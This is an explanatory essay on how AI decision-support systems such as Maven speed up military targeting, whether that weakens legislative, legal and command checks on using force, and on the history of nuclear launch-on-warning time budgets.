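# Faster military decisions through AI and the checks on using force

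## The checks on using force and the time each one needs

States rarely leave the use of military force to one person. In most democracies, a legislature has some say over whether the country goes to war, lawyers advise on what the law permits, and commanders approve or reject the strikes their staffs propose. These are institutional checks, which are required steps at which someone other than the person seeking to use force can refuse, delay or change the decision. Each check takes time because someone has to read the evidence, ask questions and wait for answers.

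Artificial intelligence (AI) has shortened the work that comes before those steps. The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and helps officers pick targets and match weapons to them. According to *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an article on the military news site Sandboxx, work that used to occupy hundreds of people for hours or even days now takes minutes. That estimate is loose, and it covers preparing a strike rather than deliberating over it. Still, faster preparation may leave people less time to reject a strike.

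Faster preparation could give reviewers more time. If a commander has to decide by noon and the file is ready at nine instead of eleven, the lawyer gains two hours. That gain can disappear if the deadline also moves earlier, or if the same staff receive ten times as many files. The first problem is usually called decision-time compression, which means less time between learning of a threat or target and having to decide whether to use force. In the 2026 war with Iran, at least some of the saved effort went into striking more targets. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before.

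### Going to war and choosing targets

International law has separate rules for the resort to force, which is a state's decision to begin hostilities, and for the many decisions about particular targets that follow. A state that claims self-defence must show that force was necessary and proportionate. During the fighting, the law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and call off attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage.

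Different people also check each kind of decision. Legislators vote on whether to go to war but never see the target list. A military lawyer can object to bombing a particular warehouse but has no say in whether the war should have started. Evidence about one kind of decision is therefore weak evidence about the other. Proof that officers rushed their target reviews, for example, would not show that a parliament had lost its vote. A nuclear warning doesn't fit this division neatly, because a leader would have to decide on both war and targets within the flight time of a missile. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts that time at under 30 minutes.

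### Who can refuse

Legislative approval applies mainly to the resort to force. Legislators weigh the reasons for a war, its aims and its likely cost, and they can vote it down or withhold the money. The strength of this check depends on whether the government has to ask first. The German Bundestag must consent before troops go on armed missions abroad. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often acted without a vote, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorised.

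Legal review happens at both levels. Before a war, government lawyers advise the president or cabinet on whether there are lawful grounds for it. During a war, military lawyers, whom the US forces call judge advocates, do this work. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, states that a judge advocate must be immediately available to commanders, who should consult one at every level. The lawyer considers the law of war, agreements with host nations and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when and how troops may fight. The lawyer only advises, and a commander who goes ahead over an objection bears the legal risk. Legal review is therefore formally a weaker check than it often is in practice.

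The commander has the power to refuse a strike. In US joint operations, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in a campaign, approves, rejects or amends the list of targets, and may delegate this. If the likely harm to civilians exceeds a threshold set for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Command approval restrains subordinates who propose targets, but it does little to restrain a commander who wants more targets unless someone more senior is overseeing them.

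### Deliberate targeting

Military doctrine sorts targets by timing. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, and dynamic targeting covers those that turn up or change during the operation. Either kind of target can be fixed or moving. A building, for example, can be a dynamic target if an enemy commander has just walked into it.

Deliberate targeting starts with target development. Analysts open an electronic folder on a facility, unit or person, work out what the target does for the enemy, and add to the folder until it holds enough intelligence to support both the operation and the legal case for it.

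Some targets then go to vetting, in which analysts at outside agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency recheck whether the commander's staff have understood the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional and reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of misidentification or may also have civilian uses, reasoning that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. A commander can therefore skip vetting or overrule an unfavourable answer without breaking any rule.

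During validation, a board or similar body formally checks each candidate target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if attacks on them are subject to conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list.

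Planners then choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The Joint Chiefs do not allow decisions based on that estimate alone. The commander approves the target list or refers the hardest cases to a higher commander, and the orders go out.

Another check takes place during the mission, when staff and crews confirm that the target is at the location recorded in the file and that striking it still serves a purpose. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful.

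Planners in this cycle normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. They usually have about five daily orders open at once: one being carried out, one being produced, two at earlier stages, and at least one whose results they are assessing. Regional commands also keep target databases in peacetime for wars they may have to fight. It is therefore hard to tell from a high daily count of strikes how long anyone spent on each. Some of the thousand targets on the first day in Iran may have been on file for years, while others may have been identified that morning.

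### Dynamic targeting

Dynamic targeting follows the sequence that soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect something, and staff confirm what and where it is and keep it in view. In the fourth step, "target", they decide whether to strike and with what. Forces then carry out any strike and assess its results.

Most of the review happens in that fourth step. Staff have to go through the rules of engagement, the law of war, the no-strike and restricted lists and the estimate of civilian harm, then choose a weapon and obtain approval. The U.S. Air Force warns that this work can make it the longest step, and that the whole sequence may have to finish in minutes. It holds that dynamic and deliberate targeting differ in the timing of the steps, not in their substance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the same general standards apply but acknowledge that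 staff may know less about a dynamic target when they strike it.

Militaries save time in several ways, each of which affects review differently. Staff work on the steps in parallel, so a lawyer may be reading a file that is still changing. Commanders settle priorities and acceptable risk beforehand, which lets them make part of the judgement under less pressure, but about a class of targets rather than the specific one under review. They also delegate the authority to strike to whichever control post has the best view of the situation. When a single armed drone both finds and hits the target, coordination and approval take even less time.

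A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes a scenario in which a commander receives an AI-generated recommendation to strike at 2.47 in the morning. He has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. Allied analysts whom he has never met have already spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements, so only the decision itself is fast.

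### How long the steps take

Public figures for these times are rough. The detailed US manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, and published doctrine gives ranges at best.

| Decision | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's vote on a war that a US president has already begun | Up to 60 days, with a possible 30 more for withdrawal | War Powers Resolution |
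| Deliberate air strike, planning stage | 72 to 96 hours | U.S. Air Force |
| Response to a nuclear missile, from its launch to its impact | Under 30 minutes | Amoroso and colleagues |
| Dynamic strike | Possibly minutes | U.S. Air Force |
| AI-recommended strike in an Australian scenario | 90 seconds, with 30 for legal advice | The Cove |
| Approval of one AI-listed target in Gaza, as an unnamed Israeli source described it | About 20 seconds | Amoroso and colleagues |

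The rows measure somewhat different things. The 60 days are a legal limit, the 30 minutes are a physical limit, and the last row is one person's account of his own part in a longer process. The Israeli military has rejected the press reports behind that account as baseless. Shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles have only seconds to work, so a crew that wants their full protection has to switch them to automatic fire in advance. This is a form of pre-delegation, in which someone grants authority beforehand to use force when stated conditions arise.

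### AI decision-support systems

Most of the AI systems in these examples are decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets or courses of action while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

Armed forces have used decision-support programs since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). The early ones ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input, as when it calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn patterns from large data sets, and users often cannot follow how they get from input to output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cautions that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens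 human judgement, when it may sometimes weaken it.

Wood and colleagues want people to name the system they mean instead of arguing about "AI" in general, because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. The distinction matters a good deal for timing, since different systems speed up different steps. Software that sorts drone video helps find targets faster. A program that nominates people to kill speeds up target development and also gives the reviewer a conclusion, but neither system makes a lawyer read faster.

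The safeguard people usually cite is a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot use force until a person approves. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can make that approval less meaningful. Amoroso and colleagues describe people deferring to a recommendation despite warning signs, or when they could have looked up information that contradicted it. They expect this to get worse under tight deadlines, when people fall back on quick judgements. Officers also have a career motive to defer, because one who overrides the software and is wrong takes the blame alone, whereas one who goes along with it can blame the software.

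### Inherent and induced time pressure

Amoroso and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between inherent and induced time pressure. Inherent time pressure comes from the threat itself. A ballistic missile in flight, for example, leaves a fixed number of minutes to respond, which no commander can extend. Induced time pressure comes from a tempo or workload that somebody chose. Their example is the reported use of AI target lists in Gaza, where an unnamed source complained that superiors judged the targeting staff by how many targets they produced.

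To illustrate induced pressure, suppose that software nominates 100 targets a day and that four reviewers work eight hours each. Their combined 32 hours allow about 19 minutes per target. If the software starts to nominate 1,000 a day, the time per target drops below two minutes, although no target has become more urgent. Increasing the number of reviewers to 40 or capping nominations at 100 a day would restore the 19 minutes.

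Commanders can relieve induced pressure by hiring reviewers, capping the target list or accepting fewer strikes, though each option has drawbacks. A government facing inherent pressure can only try to get its warning earlier or arrange its forces so that waiting is safe.

A rough way to tell inherent time pressure from induced pressure is to ask what would happen if a decision took an hour longer. The pressure is inherent if an enemy missile would land in that hour, and induced if the only effect would be a lower daily total. Many cases lie in between. A mobile rocket launcher may drive off in ten minutes, but the military chooses how many launchers to chase and how few staff to assign. Competition also blurs the line, because a commander who slows down alone may lose to one who doesn't. Amoroso and colleagues think this fear already shapes the strategy of the major powers. Still, rivals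 could in principle reduce this pressure by agreeing to slow down together, which isn't possible with an incoming missile.

### When a check has eroded

A check has eroded when people skip a required step, or when they perform it without the time, information or power to change the outcome. The first failure is easier to spot. Amoroso and colleagues describe the second as a "procedural façade of control", in which a human signs off on each action but could not have caught a mistake.

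The definition of erosion deliberately excludes some cases. A commander who omits vetting has not eroded a check, because US doctrine never required vetting, though he is certainly less protected against error. Military lawyers never had a veto, so their lack of one is not erosion either. A check erodes when the step achieves less than it used to, whatever the cause. Secrecy, staff cuts or a leader's impatience can weaken a review just as fast software can.

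The length of a review alone doesn't show whether a reviewer checked a target properly. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a target that others examined for a week, while an hour-long review may be worthless if the reviewer sees only the software's summary. Refusal rates are also ambiguous, because reviewers who approve everything may be approving without scrutiny or may be receiving good nominations. Better evidence would be a record of what reviewers could see and whether they caught errors that were planted deliberately or discovered later.

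The commander in The Cove shows that a real case can be mixed. He has the power to refuse, and the article ends by reminding its readers, "You can say no." But his information is second-hand, from a model that his own side did not build. His legal officer has 30 seconds, which is enough time to object to an obvious error but hardly enough to discover a hidden one. The review for hidden errors therefore depends on whether the allied lawyers did it during the previous sixteen hours, and the commander can only ask about that over the radio.

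## Theoretical arguments that speed weakens review, and the replies

People who expect AI to weaken the checks on using force give four main reasons. Reviewers may receive more files than they can read, software may leave out what they most need to see, rival states may push each other to hurry, and officers may come to see delay as a failing. Each argument rests on assumptions that could be false. Not all the arguments are about time, since a reviewer with a whole day can still miss information that the software left out of the file.

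### Workload

The workload argument is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that R reviewers are on duty for H hours, that N targets need review, and that each target goes through k separate reviews, such as one by an intelligence officer and one by a lawyer. If the reviewers do nothing else, the average review lasts

t = 60RH / (Nk) minutes.

If 20 reviewers are on duty for 24 hours and each of 1,000 targets is reviewed twice, the average time per review is (60 × 20 × 24) / (1,000 × 2), or 14.4 minutes. The number of targets is close to the first day's count in the war with Iran. The number of reviewers is invented, and keeping 20 on duty around the clock would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts. With only 20 people in all, each working 12 hours, the average would fall to 7.2 minutes.

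The table gives the average minutes per review for other combinations, still with two reviews per target over 24 hours. The column for 460 targets is close to the average daily pace of the war's first 13 days, when US forces struck about 6,000 targets, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command that ran the campaign.

| Reviewers on duty | 100 targets | 460 targets | 1,000 targets | 5,000 targets |
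|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 16 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 144 | 31 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 288 | 63 | 28.8 | 5.8 |

Doubling the number of reviewers allows as much time for each target as halving the target list. A commander who wanted half an hour to review each of 1,000 targets would need 42 reviewers on duty instead of 20. Short reviews are therefore partly the result of decisions about staffing.

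Software can lead a headquarters to make that decision badly. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that took 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The comparison covers targeting staff in general, so we can't tell from it how many reviewers remained. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that leaders impressed by such savings will underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement still needs. If they did, R in the formula would fall while N rose.

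The argument holds only if the average review time falls below the time a reviewer needs to find a mistake. That minimum varies with the target, and it may fall if the software puts the relevant images and reports one click away. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept that AI should in theory make cross-checking easier, but they expect some people to stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done it.

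Averages also hide how reviewers divide their time. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are simple and need only five minutes per review. The 20 reviewers would finish those in 9,000 of their 28,800 minutes, leaving a respectable 99 minutes for each review of the 100 hard cases. But this requires first sorting the easy targets from the hard ones, and if software does the sorting, a hard case it labels easy gets only five minutes.

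A campaign's pace doesn't limit the time staff have to review targets before it starts. New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the first day's strikes on Iran as "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning". If staff had already reviewed 800 of the 1,000 targets, 20 reviewers could have spent 72 minutes on each review of the other 200, less the time needed to confirm that the old files were still accurate. The busiest day of the war may have had the most review per target. The pace then dropped to a little over 400 targets a day, but staff probably had to find more of those from scratch.

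### Framing

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns that extra reviewers don't help much if they all read the same incomplete file. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a commander whose screen shows a single highlighted building while the aircraft overhead run low on fuel. The commander can approve or refuse that strike, but he can't compare it with other targets, or with not striking, if the software has filtered those options out.

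Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give too much weight to the machine's choice. In 2003, for example, US crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles trusted the system's threat classifications over conflicting human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Training a commander to distrust the software will achieve little if, unlike the Patriot crews, he never sees the conflicting evidence.

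For framing to weaken a check, the software must omit something that would have changed the decision, and the reviewer must have no practical way to find it. Talbert's experience in a training exercise meets only the first condition. He played on the enemy side, which was using AI to monitor a hotel's security cameras. A man slipped out of a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and the system gave that camera's footage a low priority. An analyst later rewound the recording by hand and recognised the man by his uneven walk. The second condition was not met because the analyst had the raw footage and time to watch it.

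Framing also makes a second review less useful. If two reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 9 percent. But if the file they both read omits the decisive fact, the second reviewer will probably miss the error too. A commander who splits the review time between them then halves the time each one has and gains almost no protection against that kind of error.

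One reply is that staffs have always filtered what commanders see. Under US Army planning guidance, a commander who is very short of time can even tell the staff to develop only one course of action. Software that lists six would widen the choice. So the argument holds only if the software filters worse than the people it replaces. That could be true even if the software is no less accurate on average, because one program used at every headquarters may overlook the same thing everywhere, while a hundred analysts tend to overlook different things.

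The argument extends to the resort to force. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) ask what happens when AI moves from the battlefield to the "war-room", where leaders decide whether to fight. A state could let a machine respond to an attack, which they call automated self-defence, or its leaders could base their decision on a threat assessment that decision-support systems helped to write.

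Erskine and Miller group the risks under four "complications":

- Machines do not share the fears and forbearance that states count on when they read each other's signals, so a conflict may escalate without anyone intending it.
- Leaders may defer to the software and lose practice in using their own judgement.
- A government that relied on opaque outputs may be unable to explain why it went to war.
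- The systems may alter the organisations that use them, including their chains of command and their capacity to learn.

They argue that speed makes the first problem worse, because faster decision cycles leave less room for human oversight and give more weight to the machine's calculations. The problem of explanation matters more for legislatures. If a minister can tell members only that a system rated an enemy attack as 80 percent likely, they have no reasoning to question, even if they have weeks to debate.

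Erskine and Miller also worry that separate agencies will build their own systems and give a leader conflicting advice. Yet conflicting advice is one of the better remedies for framing, because two systems may omit different things, and comparing them can reveal what each left out. This only helps if someone has time to make the comparison.

There is less evidence for these claims than for the use of AI in targeting. Erskine and Miller call the more direct use of AI in decisions about war "imminent and inevitable", but they acknowledge that their proposal is still speculative. Their examples are reported tests of software that predicts attacks and the routine use of AI in intelligence analysis, and neither shows a leader choosing war because of what a system left out.

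### Competition

Even a government that values slow review may give it up because it expects its rival to do the same. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which an AI system detects unusual fleet movements near a contested strait. Within minutes, leaders receive a briefing with confidence scores and recommended responses, although nobody is certain what the ships are doing. If the leaders wait to find out, they may lose the advantage, but acting immediately may start a war by mistake. Watson draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who warned that two sides, neither of which wants a war, can each feel driven to strike first only because each fears that the other will.

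A small game makes the premises easier to see. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep full review or cut it to gain speed. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps full review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps full review** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts review** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cutting review whatever B does. If B keeps review, A gets 4 by cutting it instead of 3, and if B cuts review, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both cut review and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

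Mutual restraint becomes stable if being the only fast side is worth less. If each payoff of 4 drops to 2, neither state gains by cutting review while the other keeps it. But both states cutting review is also stable, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to keep it. With these payoffs, A should keep full review if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

Restraint can also last under the original payoffs if the game is repeated. Suppose that each state keeps full review until the other cuts it, and then cuts its own for good. A state that cuts review first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If δ is the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one, keeping full review is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Even a state that cares only moderately about the future should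 therefore keep full review.

That result assumes each side can see when the other cheats, which is difficult here. Satellite images can show missile silos but not how long a lawyer spent on a file. A rival that suddenly strikes faster may have cut its reviews or hired more reviewers.

The value of speed also depends on the decision. It is high against incoming missiles, or when each side believes it could disarm the other by striking first, and much lower against a fixed building that will still be there next week. Cutting review can even help the enemy. Talbert cites public reports of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoys drew the opposing team's strikes away from the real forces, and that team lost about half of its own. The details are sketchy, but firing faster does not help a side whose targets are decoys.

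Governments act on what they believe the payoffs are, and others have an interest in those beliefs. Erskine and Miller argue that technology companies have helped to create the sense of a military AI race, for commercial reasons. In one of their examples, OpenAI told the US government that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if American companies could not train on copyrighted material while Chinese ones could. The rivalry may still be real, but the commercial motive is a reason to check whether a particular delay would do any harm before giving up a review to avoid it.

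### Changed norms about delay

Anisha Mohammed, an Oxford undergraduate, argues in Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* that reviewers may be reluctant to take their time even when they have enough of it. When a system presents its recommendation as a high-confidence assessment, disagreement can look reckless and delay can look incompetent. As these systems become normal, they change what people regard as a reasonable delay. An officer who spends 40 minutes on a file seems obstructive if everyone else takes five, even though the same time would have seemed careful when everyone took an hour.

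The US military leadership praises speed. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told commanders to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". The memo also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth promising "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

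All of these statements concern how fast the military adopts AI, not how fast lawyers should approve strikes. The norm argument holds only if the attitude spreads from procurement offices to the people who review targets. That is plausible in a hierarchy, but it would need separate evidence, such as performance reports that penalise officers for slow reviews.

The law is a partial obstacle to such a shift. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. But this rule helps a reviewer only if someone enforces it, and an officer worried about his next promotion may pay more attention to his commander than to a possible inquiry years later.

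AI could also raise the standard of care expected of commanders. The legal duty covers only feasible precautions, and AI may make more of them feasible. If a program can compare a target with every recent image of the site in a few seconds, a commander's failure to run the comparison becomes harder to defend. Whether quick checks raise the standard or fast approvals lower it depends largely on what superiors ask about after a strike.

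### The case for faster analysis

Defenders of these systems argue that people already make mistakes without them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a US airstrike hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Staff may spend most of the available hours copying data between spreadsheets and telephoning squadrons, so they are tired by the time they have to make a judgement.

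If software takes over the clerical work, the same people can spend more time on judgement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine the step in air planning that assigns aircraft and crews to targets, which now takes 12 to 18 hours. They think software could produce a schedule in minutes. People would still need to review and revise it, so the whole step might take a few hours, most of it human review. They base this estimate on delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS, which already schedule this way, not on a working military system.

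The faster schedule could also help commanders correct themselves. At present, planners lock the target list 36 hours before a mission because a late change disrupts much of the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco discuss this as an obstacle to adding targets, but a faster schedule should also make it easier to remove one when a doubt arises.

Delay can also kill people, because a rocket crew that gets ten more minutes may fire again. Let q be the chance that a target is wrong, c the share of such errors that a review catches, L the number of people a mistaken strike would kill, and d the number who die for each minute of waiting. A review of t minutes saves lives on balance only if q × c × L is greater than d × t.

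Suppose 5 percent of targets are wrong, a ten-minute review catches half of the errors, and a mistaken strike would kill 20 civilians. The review then saves half a life per target on average. If the rocket crew kills one person every ten minutes, waiting for the review loses twice as many lives as it saves. If the target is an arms depot that will still be there tomorrow, waiting loses no lives and the review is clearly worthwhile. The calculation leaves out the legal duty, which applies regardless of the result, but it shows why a single rule about speed would be a mistake. Talbert, despite his worries, also accepts that machines may have to act faster than people against missiles or swarms of drones.

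Vold, writing in the special issue that Erskine and Miller introduce, argues that decision-support systems could improve a commander's reasoning about whether to use force. A system could narrow many possible actions to the most promising ones and rank them. It could also help the commander picture how each would unfold, for instance with diagrams or simulations that lead him to question an initial hunch. Finally, it could watch for emotional and physical exhaustion, which people judge poorly in themselves and which matters because leaders often make decisions about war after nights without sleep.

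Vold stops short of recommending that governments use such systems, because the benefits may not outweigh the risks. She proposes limiting the number of options, but Talbert sees the same narrowing as a danger. Six courses of action are easier to compare than sixty, so a shorter list helps if it keeps the right ones. Another contributor, Renic, doubts that the help is worth having, because he thinks commanders who rely on these systems will fail to develop the moral and political wisdom to ask the right questions about war. This harm would develop over decades, so he could be right even if a system improves decisions in the near term.

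AI may also help commanders comply with the law of war by quickly analyzing more sources of information, according to an article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal. The article leaves the question open until there are data.

### Where the saved time goes

Both camps accept that software makes analysis faster and that people should make the hard judgements. They disagree about what a military does with the time it saves.

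Suppose that a headquarters has 480 staff-hours a day, and that each target takes four hours to prepare and 48 minutes to review. It can handle 100 targets. Software then cuts the preparation to 12 minutes. The headquarters now has a choice:

| What it does with the saved time | Targets a day | Review per target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes (before the software) | 100 | 48 minutes |
| Puts it all into review | 100 | 4 hours 36 minutes |
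| Keeps review as it was and adds targets | 480 | 48 minutes |
| Adds as many targets as commanders ask for | 1,000 | 17 minutes |

The same program makes review almost six times as long in one case and about two thirds shorter in another. The example assumes that the people who prepare targets can also review them, which is too optimistic because an image analyst can't quickly retrain as a lawyer. Still, a critic and a supporter could accept every number in the table and disagree only about which row a real headquarters would match.

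An older theory, the "law of stretched systems", holds that organisations run at capacity and use any improvement to work harder and faster. Woods, who studies how people work with machines, sets it out in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002) and bases it on observational studies in fields such as medicine and aviation. He also quotes Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner's history of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that advances in equipment meant to ease the burden on operators "were used to demand more from the operator".

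Woods generalises his law from cases and gives no figure for how often it holds. He also makes it conditional on pressure for performance and efficiency. A military could remove some of that pressure by setting a fixed limit on daily strikes or reserving a minimum time for each review. But wars usually increase it, and a commander can count the targets he has destroyed but not the mistakes that a longer review would have prevented.

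What is known about Maven fits the prediction fairly well. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that after an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology report quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. One person taking those decisions in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each. A commander would presumably delegate most of them, and not every tactical decision is a strike, but the goal hardly seems to be longer deliberation.

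Supporters sometimes count the same savings twice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software both to free staff for oversight and review and to reduce the number of staff. Both can happen to some extent, but time saved by cutting an analyst's job can't also be spent checking targets. A promise of better review would be more convincing if it included a figure, such as how many of the freed positions will go to reviewers.

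Even perfect review would not answer every objection to faster targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, notes that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Armies have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day, which would be more than 18,000 a year. Every one of those strikes could pass an honest legal review, and the destruction would still be far greater. The checks would still work, but they were never designed to replace the practical limit on violence that the AI system removes.

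### What theory cannot settle

Workload, framing and changed norms would all produce short reviews and few refusals, so those signs alone aren't enough to identify the cause. But each problem has a different remedy. If the problem is workload, extra reviewers should catch more errors. If it is framing, extra reviewers with the same files should catch few more, but access to the raw intelligence should help. If norms have changed so that officers are afraid to seem slow, they should refuse more strikes once their superiors stop penalising delay, even without extra staff or better files.

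Logic also can't establish such things as how many minutes a useful review takes, how much relevant material the software leaves out, and what share of the saved time commanders give to reviewers. Shereshevsky warns that "theory alone is not enough", and an experiment he ran with two colleagues gives him some support. It found no sign of the automation bias that legal scholars often assume.

He also leaves open what would happen without the software. In a city war between bitter enemies, an army that lost its decision-support systems might destroy much less, or might keep striking as widely as its human staff could manage.

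## Launch on warning and the record of nuclear false alarms

For more than sixty years, nuclear-armed states have relied on machines to detect an attack and on people to judge within minutes whether the warning is real. This history is the longest record of decisions about using force under inherent time pressure. Much of it concerns launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an incoming attack but before any warhead lands.

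### Why launch on warning arose

An enemy can target a missile silo years in advance because the silo never moves. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) explain in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for Congress, that this sets land-based missiles apart from other nuclear forces. Submarines on patrol are hard to find, and bombers can take off and wait for orders. A missile in a silo can only stay there or launch, and nobody can recall it after launch.

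A government that fears an attack on its silos has three choices. It can strike first, on intelligence that the enemy is preparing to attack. It can ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, in which case it knows the attack was real but may lose most of its silo missiles. Or it can launch on warning, which saves the missiles but requires its leader to trust sensors that may be wrong.

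US officials argued about launch on warning from the start. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group at George Washington University, has published many of their papers. In 1959 the science adviser Jerome Wiesner favoured sensors that would give the United States time to fire its missiles before the enemy destroyed them. A few years later an Air Force general, Bernard Schriever, made the same argument for warning satellites. A witness said that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was furious and told Schriever the country would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles instead.

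McNamara's view did not last. The Air Force deployed Minuteman, a missile that could launch within minutes, and in the early 1970s it added satellites that could detect Soviet launches. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times. By the autumn of 1979 the US nuclear war plan included it under the name "launch under attack". Soviet planning is poorly documented, but Soviet planners seem to have thought at first that their warning systems were too weak for launch on warning. Blair argued that it later became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy.

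### The time budget

Under US rules, the president decides alone, in whatever time the other steps leave. That time can't exceed the missile's flight time. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the warning system for the Armed Services Committee, puts the flight time at about 30 minutes for a Soviet land-based missile.

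Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, which gives 25 to 30 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Before the satellites existed, radar alone gave about 15 minutes' warning.

Officers then have to work out whether the attack is real. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that collects the warning data, confers with three other command posts: the Pentagon's, the Pentagon's backup in Maryland, and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War. Duty officers first hold a missile display conference. If the threat looks possible, a threat assessment conference brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference also includes the president.

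During the false alarm of November 1979, officers reached a conclusion in just under six minutes, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom (1979) passed the memo on through the White House staff in *NORAD False Alarm*. The National Security Archive, summarising other declassified records about that morning, says NORAD reached a conclusion after eight minutes.

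The last step is carrying out the order. A RAND study of 1975 estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Subtracting these figures gives a rough budget in minutes:

| | Satellite warning, quick assessment | Satellite warning, slow assessment | Radar warning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before impact | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Assessment | 6 | 8 | 6 |
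| Order and launch | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Left over | 17 | 10 | 2 |

Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary, put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes. That is less than the satellite columns suggest, probably because they leave out the time needed to reach the president, connect the advisers and explain the options. There is no good public figure for how long those steps take.

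Missiles from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. In October 1979 a falling piece of rocket set off a false warning of such a missile at a radar in Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the national security adviser's military assistant, at four in the morning. He later wrote that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

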